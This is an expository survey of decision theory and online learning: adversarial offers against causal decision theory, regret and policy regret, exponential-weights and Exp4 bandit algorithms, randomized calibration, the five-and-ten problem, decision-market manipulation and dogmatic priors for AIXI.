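A more specific defence concerns Monday's payment. Most philosophers accept that an agent's plans can reasonably change. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined the agent, causal decision theory recommends committing to take one box, and even paying to do so, because the commitment would affect what the predictor puts in the boxes. Afterwards it recommends taking both. Similarly, if both boxes are transparent, evidential decision theory recommends committing to one box before the agent looks and taking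 both afterwards. The recommendation changes in the first case because the agent can no longer influence the contents, and in the second because its choice is no longer evidence about them. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The only difference is that on Tuesday the agent treats the choice as its own present act instead of forecasting it.

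One could revise the theory so that on Tuesday the agent follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday. Declining both offers is better than paying 20 cents to avoid the second, so this agent keeps its money on Monday. But the original offer involves only one choice, so the agent has no earlier plan to follow and still buys a box. The revision also makes choices depend on irrelevant history. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan it would have committed to before its first decision, it takes one box on Saturday. It would have taken both boxes if it had not had the peppermint decision to make on Thursday.

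Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, questions the argument's assumption that a buyer following the causal rule uses the probabilities they had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of the theory in which an option must have the highest expected value at the moment of choice, when the buyer knows what they are about to do. No option passes this test. If the buyer is about to buy B1, then B2 looks better, and vice versa. If the buyer is about to decline, both boxes are probably full, so buying looks better. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

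If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, no choice or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that declining is still better than buying, but can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance in such a case. Either way, the theory no longer recommends buying. But the seller can always foresee how a deterministic program's indecision will end, and the program has to do something. A theory that permits every option or none therefore doesn't protect deterministic programs, which are the agents that most need protection.

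Other replies change how the buyer represents uncertainty. A buyer with no grounds for an exact probability that a box is full might consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. The worst case for buying either box is that it is probably empty, so the buyer declines. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case for either option is an empty opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes to be sure of the $1,000. The method therefore avoids the loss in the Adversarial Offer and preserves the causal verdict on Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and Conitzer list it among the changes worth considering. In *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, Borchert (2023) argues that The Frustrater is no counterexample to causal decision theory if evidence can be too unspecific to support exact probabilities. Borchert thinks the same considerations apply to the Adversarial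 Offer.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, keeps exact probabilities but drops risk neutrality. He uses Lara Buchak's rule, which starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a probability of 1/2 a weight of 1/4. Suppose the agent in The Frustrater assigns probability 0.5 to the envelope having been predicted and 0.25 to each box. Box A then offers a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100, so it is worth $50 × 0.75² + $50 × 0.25², or $31.25, which is less than the $40 in the envelope. Solomon concludes that the intuition in favour of the envelope reflects an attitude to risk, and that causal theorists can either accept the attitude or dismiss it as they do elsewhere. He grants that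 the result depends on the agent's caution and probabilities.

Caution can also protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. If each box has an even chance of being full, the weighted value of buying one is −$1 + $3 × 1/4, or −25 cents, and the buyer declines. But a seller who is right 90 per cent of the time could put in $5 instead of $3. At least one box then has a weighted value of 25 cents or more after the $1 price, so the buyer buys it, but the box bought contains only 50 cents on average. Caution therefore makes a causal agent harder to exploit, but a seller who knows how cautious the agent is can work out how much to offer.

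None of this forces anyone to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The offers count against a particular way of calculating value, and agents who follow any of several revised theories can decline them. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the usual case for taking both boxes, that doing so pays more whatever the opaque box contains, rests on a false principle. They defend taking both on different grounds.

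### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and colleagues reduce the offer to two options. The sure option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this same problem, chooses the sure option, and 0 if it chooses the risky one. They use this case to show that assuming an ideal Bayesian agent that knows every mathematical truth can lead to a contradiction.

Suppose an agent has that knowledge, is deterministic and always takes the option that pays more. What its program outputs on this problem is a mathematical fact, so the agent knows it before choosing. There are two possibilities:

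- The program chooses the sure option. The agent then knows that the risky option pays 1, which is more than 1/2, so it takes the risky option.
- The program chooses the risky option. The agent then knows that the risky option pays 0, so it takes the sure option.

In both cases the agent does the opposite of what its program does, which is impossible because the agent is the program. So no agent can have all three properties. The reasoning resembles the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" can be neither true nor false.

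An ordinary program that doesn't know everything about itself has no such trouble. It gets 1/2 if it returns the sure option and 0 if it returns the risky one. A deterministic agent can never get the payoff of 1, because the risky option pays 1 only in rounds when the agent doesn't choose it. But it can secure 1/2 in every round by always taking the sure option, whereas in penny matching against a copy of itself it loses whatever it does. The coverage criterion leads the agent to take the sure option in the long run.

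The evidential rule also recommends the sure option, because the risky option pays 0 given that the agent takes it. The causal rule values the risky option at *q*, the agent's probability that its program chooses the sure option, and recommends the risky option whenever *q* is above 1/2. Suppose an agent that follows the causal rule faces the offer repeatedly, sets *q* to the share of past rounds in which it took the sure option, and takes the sure option in the first round and in ties. After the first round, *q* is 1, so the agent takes the risky option and gets 0. That lowers *q* to 1/2, a tie, so it takes the sure option again. It keeps alternating and earns an average of 1/4 a round, half of what it would earn by always taking the sure option.

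Regret also gives bad advice here. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a deterministic agent's regret on this offer is bound to be high, and a short calculation shows how high. Suppose the agent takes the sure option in a share *p* of rounds. It earns 1/2 in those rounds and nothing in the others, so its average reward is *p*/2. Take a pool of two hypotheses, "always sure" and "always risky". The first would have earned 1/2 a round. The usual formula for regret holds the environment's predictions fixed, so it credits "always risky" with 1 in every round when the agent took the sure option and with 0 in the rest, an average of *p*. The agent's regret per round is therefore

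max(*p*, 1/2) − *p*/2.

| Share of rounds with the sure option | Average reward | Best fixed hypothesis | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Regret is lowest, at 1/4 a round, when the agent takes the sure option half the time, so no deterministic agent can make it vanish. The agent that minimizes regret earns 1/4 a round, the same as the causal learner that alternates. An agent that always takes the sure option earns twice as much but has twice the regret, so by this measure it does no better than an agent that always takes the risky option and earns nothing.

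Even this much guidance is lost if the pool also contains a hypothesis that computes the agent's choice in each round and recommends the other option. The formula credits this hypothesis with 1 whenever the agent took the sure option and with 1/2 whenever it took the risky one, an average of *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. Subtracting the agent's average reward of *p*/2 leaves 1/2 for any *p*, so all deterministic agents have the same regret, including the one that earns the most and the one that earns nothing.

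Ordinary regret credits the risky option with a payoff that the agent could never have collected. Policy regret avoids this by accounting for how the environment would have reacted to a different program, which the terms of the offer specify here. A program that always took the risky option would have earned 0 in every round, so an agent that always takes the sure option has zero policy regret relative to the two fixed rules. Ordinary regret can vanish on this offer only if the agent makes choices that the environment can't predict, for instance by tossing a coin.

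## Randomizing the choice

If an agent draws its choice at random, it can change its probability of taking an option in small steps, even though each choice is all or nothing. An opponent who runs a copy of the agent's program then learns the probabilities but not the result of the next draw.

Suppose an agent playing matching pennies lays heads with probability *q*, and the opponent knows *q*. The opponent's best reply is the face that the agent is more likely to lay, so the agent wins with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is smaller. At *q* = 0.7 it wins 30 per cent of the rounds. If it flips a fair coin, it wins half of them, whatever the opponent does. But it then learns nothing from experience, and wins only half the rounds even against an opponent who always lays heads. To do better, the agent has to adjust its probabilities from experience without becoming easy to predict.

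### Exponential weights

One way to do this is to give every hypothesis in the pool a weight, starting at 1, and to raise the weights of those that do well. If *x*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) is the reward that the recommendation of hypothesis *i* would have brought in round *t*, the update is

*w*<sub>i</sub>(*t* + 1) = *w*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) exp(η*x*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)),

where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. In each round the agent follows a hypothesis drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

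An agent plays penny matching with two hypotheses, "always heads" and "always tails", and η = 0.1. If the opponent lays heads every time, the weight of "always tails" reaches 2.72 after ten rounds, and the agent plays tails with probability 0.73. After 50 rounds this probability is above 0.99.

Suppose the opponent computes the agent's probabilities each round and lays the likelier face, or heads in a tie. The agent wins the first round with probability 0.5. The probability of tails then rises to 0.525, so the opponent lays tails and the agent wins with probability 0.475. That makes the weights equal again, and the cycle repeats. The agent wins 48.75 per cent of the rounds on average, or 49.9 per cent with η = 0.01. Playing the best reply to the opponent's past moves can lose every round, because that strategy switches completely from one face to the other when the opponent's most frequent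 face changes.

The total weight of the pool gives a general bound on regret. Let *G* be the sum of the agent's expected rewards over *T* rounds, *G*<sub>i</sub> the total reward of hypothesis *i*, and *N* the number of hypotheses. Rewards are between 0 and 1, and η is at most 1.

1. The final total weight is at least exp(η*G*<sub>i</sub>), because it includes the weight of hypothesis *i*.
2. If the agent's expected reward in a round is *g*, that round multiplies the total weight by at most exp((η + 0.72η²)*g*).
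3. The total weight starts at *N*, so it ends at no more than *N* exp((η + 0.72η²)*G*).

Comparing the first and third steps and taking logarithms gives

*G*<sub>i</sub> − *G* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + 0.72η*T*.

The first term accounts for learning slowly, and the second for reacting too strongly. With two hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, regret is at most about 141, or 0.014 a round. With a million rounds and η = 0.001, it is at most about 0.0014 a round. The bound requires no assumption about how the rewards arise. *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, also makes no assumption about how a sequence of bits arises when it compares a predictor's expected mistakes on the sequence with those of the best expert.

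### Learning from one reward at a time

The update uses the rewards of options the agent didn't take, which a forecaster can work out but most agents can't. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of choosing a route for data packets through a network. The sender learns only how well the route it used performed, and it may have no sound statistical model of the routes' performance.

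Their algorithm Exp4 estimates the missing rewards. Suppose there are *K* options and *N* experts, and choose a number γ between 0 and 1. Each round then has five steps:

1. Every expert recommends an option, or a probability for each option.
2. The agent averages the recommendations according to the experts' weights. It multiplies the result by 1 − γ and adds γ/*K* to the probability of every option.
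3. The agent draws an option and receives its reward.
4. It credits that option with the reward divided by the probability of drawing it, and credits the others with zero.
5. It multiplies each expert's weight by exp(γ*ŷ*/*K*), where *ŷ* is the credit earned by the expert's recommendation.

The division in step 4 compensates for how rarely the agent chooses some options. If an option gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent chooses it with probability 0.1, the option gets a credit of 5 one time in ten and zero otherwise, which averages 0.5. The extra γ/*K* ensures that the agent keeps trying every option. Without it, the agent might abandon an option that gave low rewards at first and never find out that it had improved.

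Auer and colleagues prove that the best expert's expected total exceeds that of Exp4 by at most

(*e* − 1)γ*G*<sub>best</sub> + (*K* ln *N*)/γ,

where *G*<sub>best</sub> is the best expert's total and the pool includes an expert that gives all options equal probability. If the agent knows the number of rounds and sets γ accordingly, the bound is about 2.63√(*TK* ln *N*). With two options and 1,000 experts, this is about 980 after 10,000 rounds and 9,800 after a million, so the regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A pool of a million experts raises the bound by only 41 per cent, because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

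The bound depends much more on the number of options. McMahan and Streeter, in *Tighter Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, call the bound poor when there are many options and few experts, and give an algorithm with a tighter bound. But Auer and colleagues show that any algorithm, over any number of rounds, can face rewards that make its regret against the best single option at least a constant multiple of √(*KT*).

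They also give a version whose regret per round goes to zero with probability 1, even when another player sets the rewards. In a zero-sum game, their methods bring a player's average payoff up to the value of the game without the player knowing the rules. In penny matching, that value is 1/2.

### What the environment must not know

These guarantees hold even if the adversary knows the agent's program and the results of all earlier draws, as long as it does not know the current draw. Oesterheld said in the interview with Filan that the environment may flip a coin too, but "it can only flip a different coin".

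Step 4 of Exp4 depends on this assumption, because the credits are right on average only if an option's reward is the same whether or not the agent draws it. Suppose a penny-matching opponent can foresee the draw. The face the agent lays then always earns a reward of 0, so every credit is 0 and the weights never change. The agent keeps drawing heads and tails with equal probability and loses every round. Its regret is at least 1/2 per round, as it is for a deterministic program.

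### Forecasts drawn at random

Randomizing also lets a forecaster escape Dawid's rule. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature and shows that a randomizing forecaster can bring its forecasts arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence.

A short proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a finite zero-sum game, the theorem guarantees a player some randomized strategy that does as well as learning the opponent's randomized strategy before replying to it. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it to the nearest percentage point. Over a long enough period, these forecasts would be nearly calibrated. By the theorem, the forecaster has a randomized strategy that is also nearly calibrated and doesn't require knowing Nature's strategy.

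Suppose the forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.50, each with probability 1/2. Dawid's rule requires rain after 0.49 and a dry day after 0.50, but Nature can't follow it, because it must choose the weather without knowing which forecast will come up. Over many days, rain is therefore about equally frequent after both. Nature could still make both forecasts wrong by producing rain much more or less than half the time, but the forecaster would then raise or lower both numbers.

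In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report that the calibration error of several randomized methods shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of days, apart from a small fixed tolerance. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many days. They prove that this rate can't be improved in general.

The forecaster must keep the draw secret until nothing can change the outcome. That is easy with the weather, which doesn't react to forecasts, but harder with a bank run, because depositors may read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Since the method works without any knowledge of the weather, good calibration by itself doesn't show that a forecaster is an expert.

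### The Simplified Adversarial Offer with two coins

Randomizing choices can make regret vanish without maximizing reward. Suppose the predictor in the Simplified Adversarial Offer runs the agent's program with its own coin. The sure option still gives a reward of 1/2, and the risky option gives a reward of 1 if the predictor's run takes the sure option. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an agent with independent randomness can achieve vanishing regret, but they don't work out this version, so the figures below come from a separate calculation.

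Let *p* be the probability that the program takes the sure option. The agent earns 1/2 when it takes that option. When it takes the risky one, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, it earns 1 with probability *p*. Its expected reward is

*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*p* = 3*p*/2 − *p*².

"Always sure" would have earned 1/2 per round, and "always risky" would have earned *p* if the predictor's runs had stayed the same. The expected regret per round is therefore max(1/2, *p*) − 3*p*/2 + *p*².

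| Probability of the sure option | Expected reward | Best fixed hypothesis | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 5/16 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Regret vanishes only at *p* = 1/2, where the agent gets an average reward of 1/2 a round. The highest average reward is 9/16, at *p* = 3/4. Exponential weights would move an agent from 3/4 down towards 1/2, because at 3/4 the risky option has a higher average reward than the sure one. But each shift towards the risky option makes the predictor's run less likely to take the sure option, which lowers the risky option's average reward. Regret doesn't account for this drop. In this case, a regret minimizer with a private coin gets no more reward than a deterministic agent that always takes the sure option.

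### A Newcomb problem in which low regret means low reward

The difference can be much larger. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld described two boxes filled by an environment that knows the agent's probabilities. For every percentage point of probability the agent gives the left box, the environment puts about a million dollars in each box. It then adds one dollar to the right box. An agent that always takes the left box gets $100 million, and one that always takes the right box gets $1. Yet an agent that minimizes regret must learn to take the right box, since it always contains a dollar more.

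The appendix to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues gives a version with rewards between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the agent takes the first option, the payoffs are:

- first option: 1/4 + *p*/2
- second option: 1/4 + *p*/2 + *p*/4

The agent's expected reward is 1/4 + *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*p*/4, which rises with *p* from 1/4 if the agent never takes the first option to 3/4 if it always does. The second option is never worse than the first, so regret is measured against "always second", which would have earned 1/4 + 3*p*/4 at the same *p*. Regret is therefore *p*²/4, which is zero only at *p* = 0. There the agent earns 1/4 instead of the 3/4 it could have earned by always taking the first option.

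At *p* = 1/2, for example, the first option yields 0.5 and the second yields 0.625, so a learner shifts towards the second. At *p* = 0.1, they yield 0.3 and 0.325. The second option still yields more, but both yield far less than the first did at *p* = 1/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a version in which the second option gives the same reward as the first. Every agent then has zero regret, whatever it does, although the reward still ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. A regret minimizer might end up with any reward in that range.

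Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may accept the verdict on the first version. Given the agent's probabilities, the second option yields more reward, and regret minimization follows the same reasoning as causal decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial, but think it undesirable to require an agent to minimize its reward here. They object that evaluating actions by regret holds the probabilities fixed, although the agent's program determines them and the environment responds to them.

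### Policy regret as a reply

A defender of regret can answer with policy regret, which lets the environment respond to the rule used for comparison. In the Newcomb variant, always taking the first option would have earned 3/4 a round. An agent that always takes the second option earns 1/4, so its policy regret is 1/2 a round, and an agent that always takes the first has none.

The block method of Arora and colleagues can find the better option here if the environment has a short memory. Suppose the environment estimates *p* from the agent's last ten choices instead of reading the program. In a block of 100 rounds, the previous block affects at most the first ten. Choosing the first option for a whole block therefore averages close to 3/4, and choosing the second averages close to 1/4, so a learner that compares these averages comes to prefer the first.

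Learning in blocks is slow. Over a million rounds, with two options and an environment that remembers one round, the main term in Arora and colleagues' bound on policy regret is about 43,000, while the corresponding bound on ordinary regret is about 3,100. They didn't know whether a better method could close the gap.

Blocks also make the agent easy to predict. Suppose a penny-matching opponent always lays the face that the agent laid in the previous round. An agent that plays in blocks of 100 can win only when it changes face between blocks, so it wins at most one round in 100. Its policy regret is still close to zero, because always laying the same face would have won almost nothing. Choosing by a fair coin toss would have won half the rounds, and alternating faces nearly all of them. Comparing the agent with sequences that switch often would reveal the loss, but the bounds for such sequences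 weaken as the number of switches grows.

An environment that runs a copy of the learner may respond to the learner's entire history, so the bounded-memory guarantee doesn't cover it. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that copies Exp3, the version of Exp4 without experts, and gives each option a loss equal to its current probability. The probabilities become equal, so with two options the learner loses 1/2 per round. If the learner had always taken the same option, its average loss would have been close to zero, because the copy would have lowered that option's probability, and therefore its loss, as it kept losing.

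The choice of comparison rules affects policy regret even when the environment's response is known. In the offer with two coins, "always sure" earns 1/2 and "always risky" earns 0, so an agent with *p* = 1/2 has no policy regret against these two rules. It has a policy regret of 1/16 a round only if the comparison rules also include "take the sure option with probability 3/4".

### Whether rationality should require a coin

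Oesterheld and colleagues argue that relying on randomness is practical because an artificial agent can almost always randomize independently of its environment. To predict the agent's draws, an adversary would need the source code, the exact state of the machine, which determines the output of a pseudo-random number generator, and the exact content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream or a hardware source of random numbers. People find it harder to randomize, but none of these theories applies directly to people.

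The group is nevertheless reluctant to build the assumption into a theory of rational choice. They want the theory to assume as little as possible about the decision problem, and they can imagine agents without private randomness. They find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on such cases being rare. For example, developers might save a program's complete state, including the seed of its random number generator, and run it forward from there. If they also had a record of all its other inputs, they could predict every draw. A hardware source of randomness would prevent this, but the agent's protection would then come from its equipment.

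This objection limits where the guarantees apply but doesn't show that they are wrong. A machine with a private coin can use Exp4 to get the regret bound. The Newcomb variant is a more serious problem for regret as a standard of rationality, because the agent there has a private coin and low regret still leads it to the lowest reward.

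## Hypotheses that profit because they are never tested

An agent that learns only the reward of the option it takes can hold a false belief about the other options forever. If it relies on a hypothesis that gives an option a low value, it avoids that option and never collects the evidence against the hypothesis. Unlike in penny matching, no opponent has to arrange the rewards. The agent can keep avoiding an option even if it is the best one in every round. The hypothesis keeps its influence because the agent's choices follow predictably from its estimates.

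### The five-and-ten problem

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a $10 bill, which gives a reward of 1. The agent gets its estimates from a logical inductor, a market in mathematical sentences that no efficient trader can exploit. In each round, it compares the market's expected reward given that it takes the $5 with the expected reward given that it takes the $10. It takes the $5 if the first is higher, and otherwise takes the $10. With some logical inductors, this agent ends up always taking the $5.

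The estimates come from conditional contracts. The buyer of a contract on taking 10 pays a price *q* and receives the reward if the agent takes 10. If the agent takes 5, the contract is void and the buyer gets *q* back. A trader can build this contract from ordinary shares by buying one share that pays the reward if the agent takes 10 and selling *q* shares that each pay 1 in the same case. If the agent takes 5, all of these shares are worthless and no money changes hands.

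Garrabrant imagines a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The rich trader uses its money to hold the price of contracts on taking 5 at about 0.5 and the price of contracts on taking 10 at about 0.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
3. The reward is 0.5, as the first price predicted, so the trader loses nothing on those contracts.
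4. The contracts on taking 10 are void, so the trader loses nothing on them either.
5. The trader is as rich as before and does the same in the next round.

If the agent took 10 even once, the trader would owe 1 on every contract it had sold for almost nothing. But the agent never takes 10, so it earns 0.5 a round instead of 1. The argument assumes that each round's result is known before the next round begins. If results take longer to arrive, the trader can do the same thing in a series of rounds spaced far enough apart.

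Other traders may correctly predict that taking 10 yields 1. They can buy the underpriced contracts, but those contracts are void for them too, so they never make the profit that would let them move the price. The market remains a logical inductor, because nobody can make an unlimited profit from bets that never settle.

A tiny mispricing is enough to make the better option look worthless. A conditional estimate is the price of the share that pays the reward if the agent takes 10, divided by the price of the share that pays 1 if the agent takes 10. Both prices approach zero as the agent keeps taking 5. If the second share costs a tenth of a cent, the first can cost anything from zero to a tenth of a cent, so the estimate can be anything from 0 to 1.

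### Whether the rich trader is typical

The example shows that the logical induction criterion permits this failure, but not how common it is. In the published algorithm, a trader's share of the starting money depends on its place in an arbitrary list, so one trader could start with most of it.

A reader of Garrabrant's post asked whether such a trader was representative of the difficulty. Another replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. This reader expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in highly capable agents, but called this a difficult question.

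The first reader also proposed adding traders rich enough to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum, so that the troublesome trader would lose its money. This doesn't work, because the contracts on taking 10 are void whenever the agent takes 5, even if the market gives taking 10 a probability of 0.05. The trader can lose money on those contracts only if the agent sometimes takes 10.

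A further exchange in the comments suggested an easier solution to this particular example. The agent's reward is a simple function of its choice, so the market can soon prove that taking 10 yields 1. Suppose the market prices every proved sentence at 1 and keeps its other prices consistent with the rules of logic. Then "the agent takes 10 and gets 1" must have the same price as "the agent takes 10", and the conditional estimate is 1 as long as that price is above zero. The difficulty remains when the agent can't prove what reward an option yields and has to learn it from experience. Most decisions are like this, including whether to try an unfamiliar restaurant.

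### Spurious proofs

An agent that relies on proofs can make the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace it to Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Suppose an agent searches for a proof of what it would get from each bill, and acts on the first one it finds. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument runs:

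1. Suppose *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. The formal system can prove this by working through the first three steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof.

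The agent therefore takes the $5, unless its search first finds a proof of the correct payoffs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that the result is the same whether an adversary supplies the proof or the agent finds it unaided. According to Demski and Garrabrant, further learning or thought doesn't correct the error. The second half of *P* isn't false, but it is useless as advice, because it only concerns what follows from an action the agent never takes.

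One remedy, often called the chicken rule, is for the agent to defy any proof about what it will do. If it proves that it won't take the $10, it immediately takes the $10. The system can also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, which is true. If it proved *P* as well, it could conclude that the agent doesn't take the $10, because the same action can't yield both $0 and $10. The agent would find that proof and take the $10, making the conclusion false. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't prove *P*. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes the rule as a form of diagonalization, which is also the technique that defeats forecasters.

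### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional bets to make real decisions. In a decision market, experts forecast the result of each action, the decision maker uses the forecasts to pick one, and bets on the other actions are void. As *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes, experts neither gain nor lose money in a void market, so they can manipulate it at no cost. Unlike the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem, who only avoids a loss, an expert in a decision market can profit from a false forecast.

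*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B an 80 per cent chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70 and 80. If the expert reports them honestly, the manager hires B. The expert then earns nothing, because the only forecast the expert improved was A's, and it is void when A isn't hired. If the expert also lowers the forecast for B to 65 per cent, the manager hires A and pays the expert for improving A's forecast.

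Suppose the manager pays $1,000 times the improvement in the score 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the project finishes on time and 0 if not. By the expert's own beliefs, raising the forecast for A from 60 to 70 per cent earns $10 on average. Lowering the forecast for B from 80 to 65 per cent would lose $22.50 on average if B got the job, but the manager has hired A, so the market on B is void. The expert gains $10, and the manager gets a developer with a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time instead of one with an 80 per cent chance.

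Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalized this problem in 2010. They proved that if the decision maker in a decision market always picks the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best policy for every expert. Chen and colleagues extended the result by showing that a scoring rule can do this exactly when the decision maker gives every action a positive chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are.

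Every action must have some chance of being chosen if honesty is to be strictly better for every expert. Suppose instead that the final forecasts rule out hiring B, and two experts disagree only about B. Any given report has the same expected payment for both experts, because the payment never depends on how B would have done. Both therefore rank their two honest reports the same way, so at least one of them can expect to do no worse by submitting the other's report.

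If every action has a positive probability, the decision maker can restore the expert's incentive to be honest by dividing each payment by the probability of the action taken. The algorithm Exp4 corrects its credits in the same way. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. The expert's expected payment for improving the forecast for A is now $10 whichever developer has the better forecast, because the payment grows in proportion as the chance of receiving it shrinks. Lowering the forecast for B to 65 per cent costs the expert an expected $22.50, even though the manager will probably hire A. A dishonest expert who does both therefore expects to lose $12.50, while an honest expert expects to gain $10.

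This guarantee covers one forecast at a time. An expert who plans to make several may still mislead the other experts first and profit from correcting them later.

The method is also expensive. The manager has to multiply payments by 20 at a probability of 0.05 and by 100 at 0.01, so the largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A manager whose largest payment before the division is $100 and who can afford $2,000 must give each developer at least a 5 per cent chance. The manager must then hire the worse developer if the draw selects them, which Chen and colleagues admit is "simply not credible behavior". In a later article, Chen, Kash and colleagues also consider asking a single expert to recommend an action instead of forecasting the result of every action.

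### Priors that predict disaster

Bayesian agents can get stuck even when no trading is involved. AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Marcus Hutter, extends Solomonoff's forecasting method to choosing actions. Its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, and it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons.

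They begin with an ordinary universal prior and add one more environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment produces exactly what the ordinary prior predicts. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this going to "hell", and they call the result a dogmatic prior. The new environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior gets ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. As shares of the total, the weights are

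1/(1 + ε) for the new environment and ε/(1 + ε) for the ordinary prior.

Let the value of a course of action be its expected future reward, averaged so that it lies between 0 and 1. The new environment gives any deviation a value of 0, and the ordinary prior gives it at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects a value above ε from following the policy, it keeps following the policy.

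With ε = 0.1, for example, deviating is worth at most 0.091. An agent that expects 0.2 from the left button will keep pressing it, even if the ordinary prior alone would value the right button at 0.9. Experience doesn't change this, because both parts of the prior predict the same observations as long as the agent presses the left button, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The agent deviates only if the value it expects from following the policy becomes very low.

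A bad prior does much less damage in forecasting than in choosing actions, because every outcome tests every forecaster and the extra loss from a low starting weight is bounded. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but Leike and Hutter explain that it doesn't generally learn the value of actions it doesn't take. They also prove that if only a fixed number of steps count, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal one.

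*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture. It pairs each environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior puts much more weight on the copy than on the original.

Leike and Hutter show with a dogmatic prior that giving every computable environment some weight isn't enough to prevent this behavior. Their result leaves open whether a reasonable prior would behave this way. But a universal prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, and they report that nobody has found a natural way to make that choice, so it's hard to dismiss the dogmatic prior as one nobody would choose.

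AIXI can also lose much more by testing a hypothesis than the agents considered so far. If the prediction of disaster is true, a single deviation destroys all future reward. In the framework of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent considers only the current round, where it can lose at most 1 by testing. To reduce the problem, Leike and Hutter mention making AIXI explore more than its prior recommends or making it optimistic about what it hasn't tried.

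### Exploring with small probability

In the five-and-ten problem, exploration does work. Garrabrant considers an agent that takes each option with at least some small probability ε, even when it expects the other to pay more. The agent doesn't need a coin, because it can use the market's prices:

1. If the market's probability that the agent takes 5 is below ε, take 5.
2. If the market's probability that the agent takes 10 is below ε, take 10.
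3. Otherwise, take the option with the higher expected reward, as before.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent would otherwise always take 5. If the market's probability for 10 stayed below 0.01, the agent would take 10 every time, and a trader could keep profiting by buying shares in "the agent takes 10" for less than a cent. So the probability can't stay below 0.01. This resembles the sentence about its own price, with a threshold of 1 cent instead of 50. The probability stays close to 0.01, and the agent takes 10 in about one round in a hundred, at times that no efficient trader can reliably predict.

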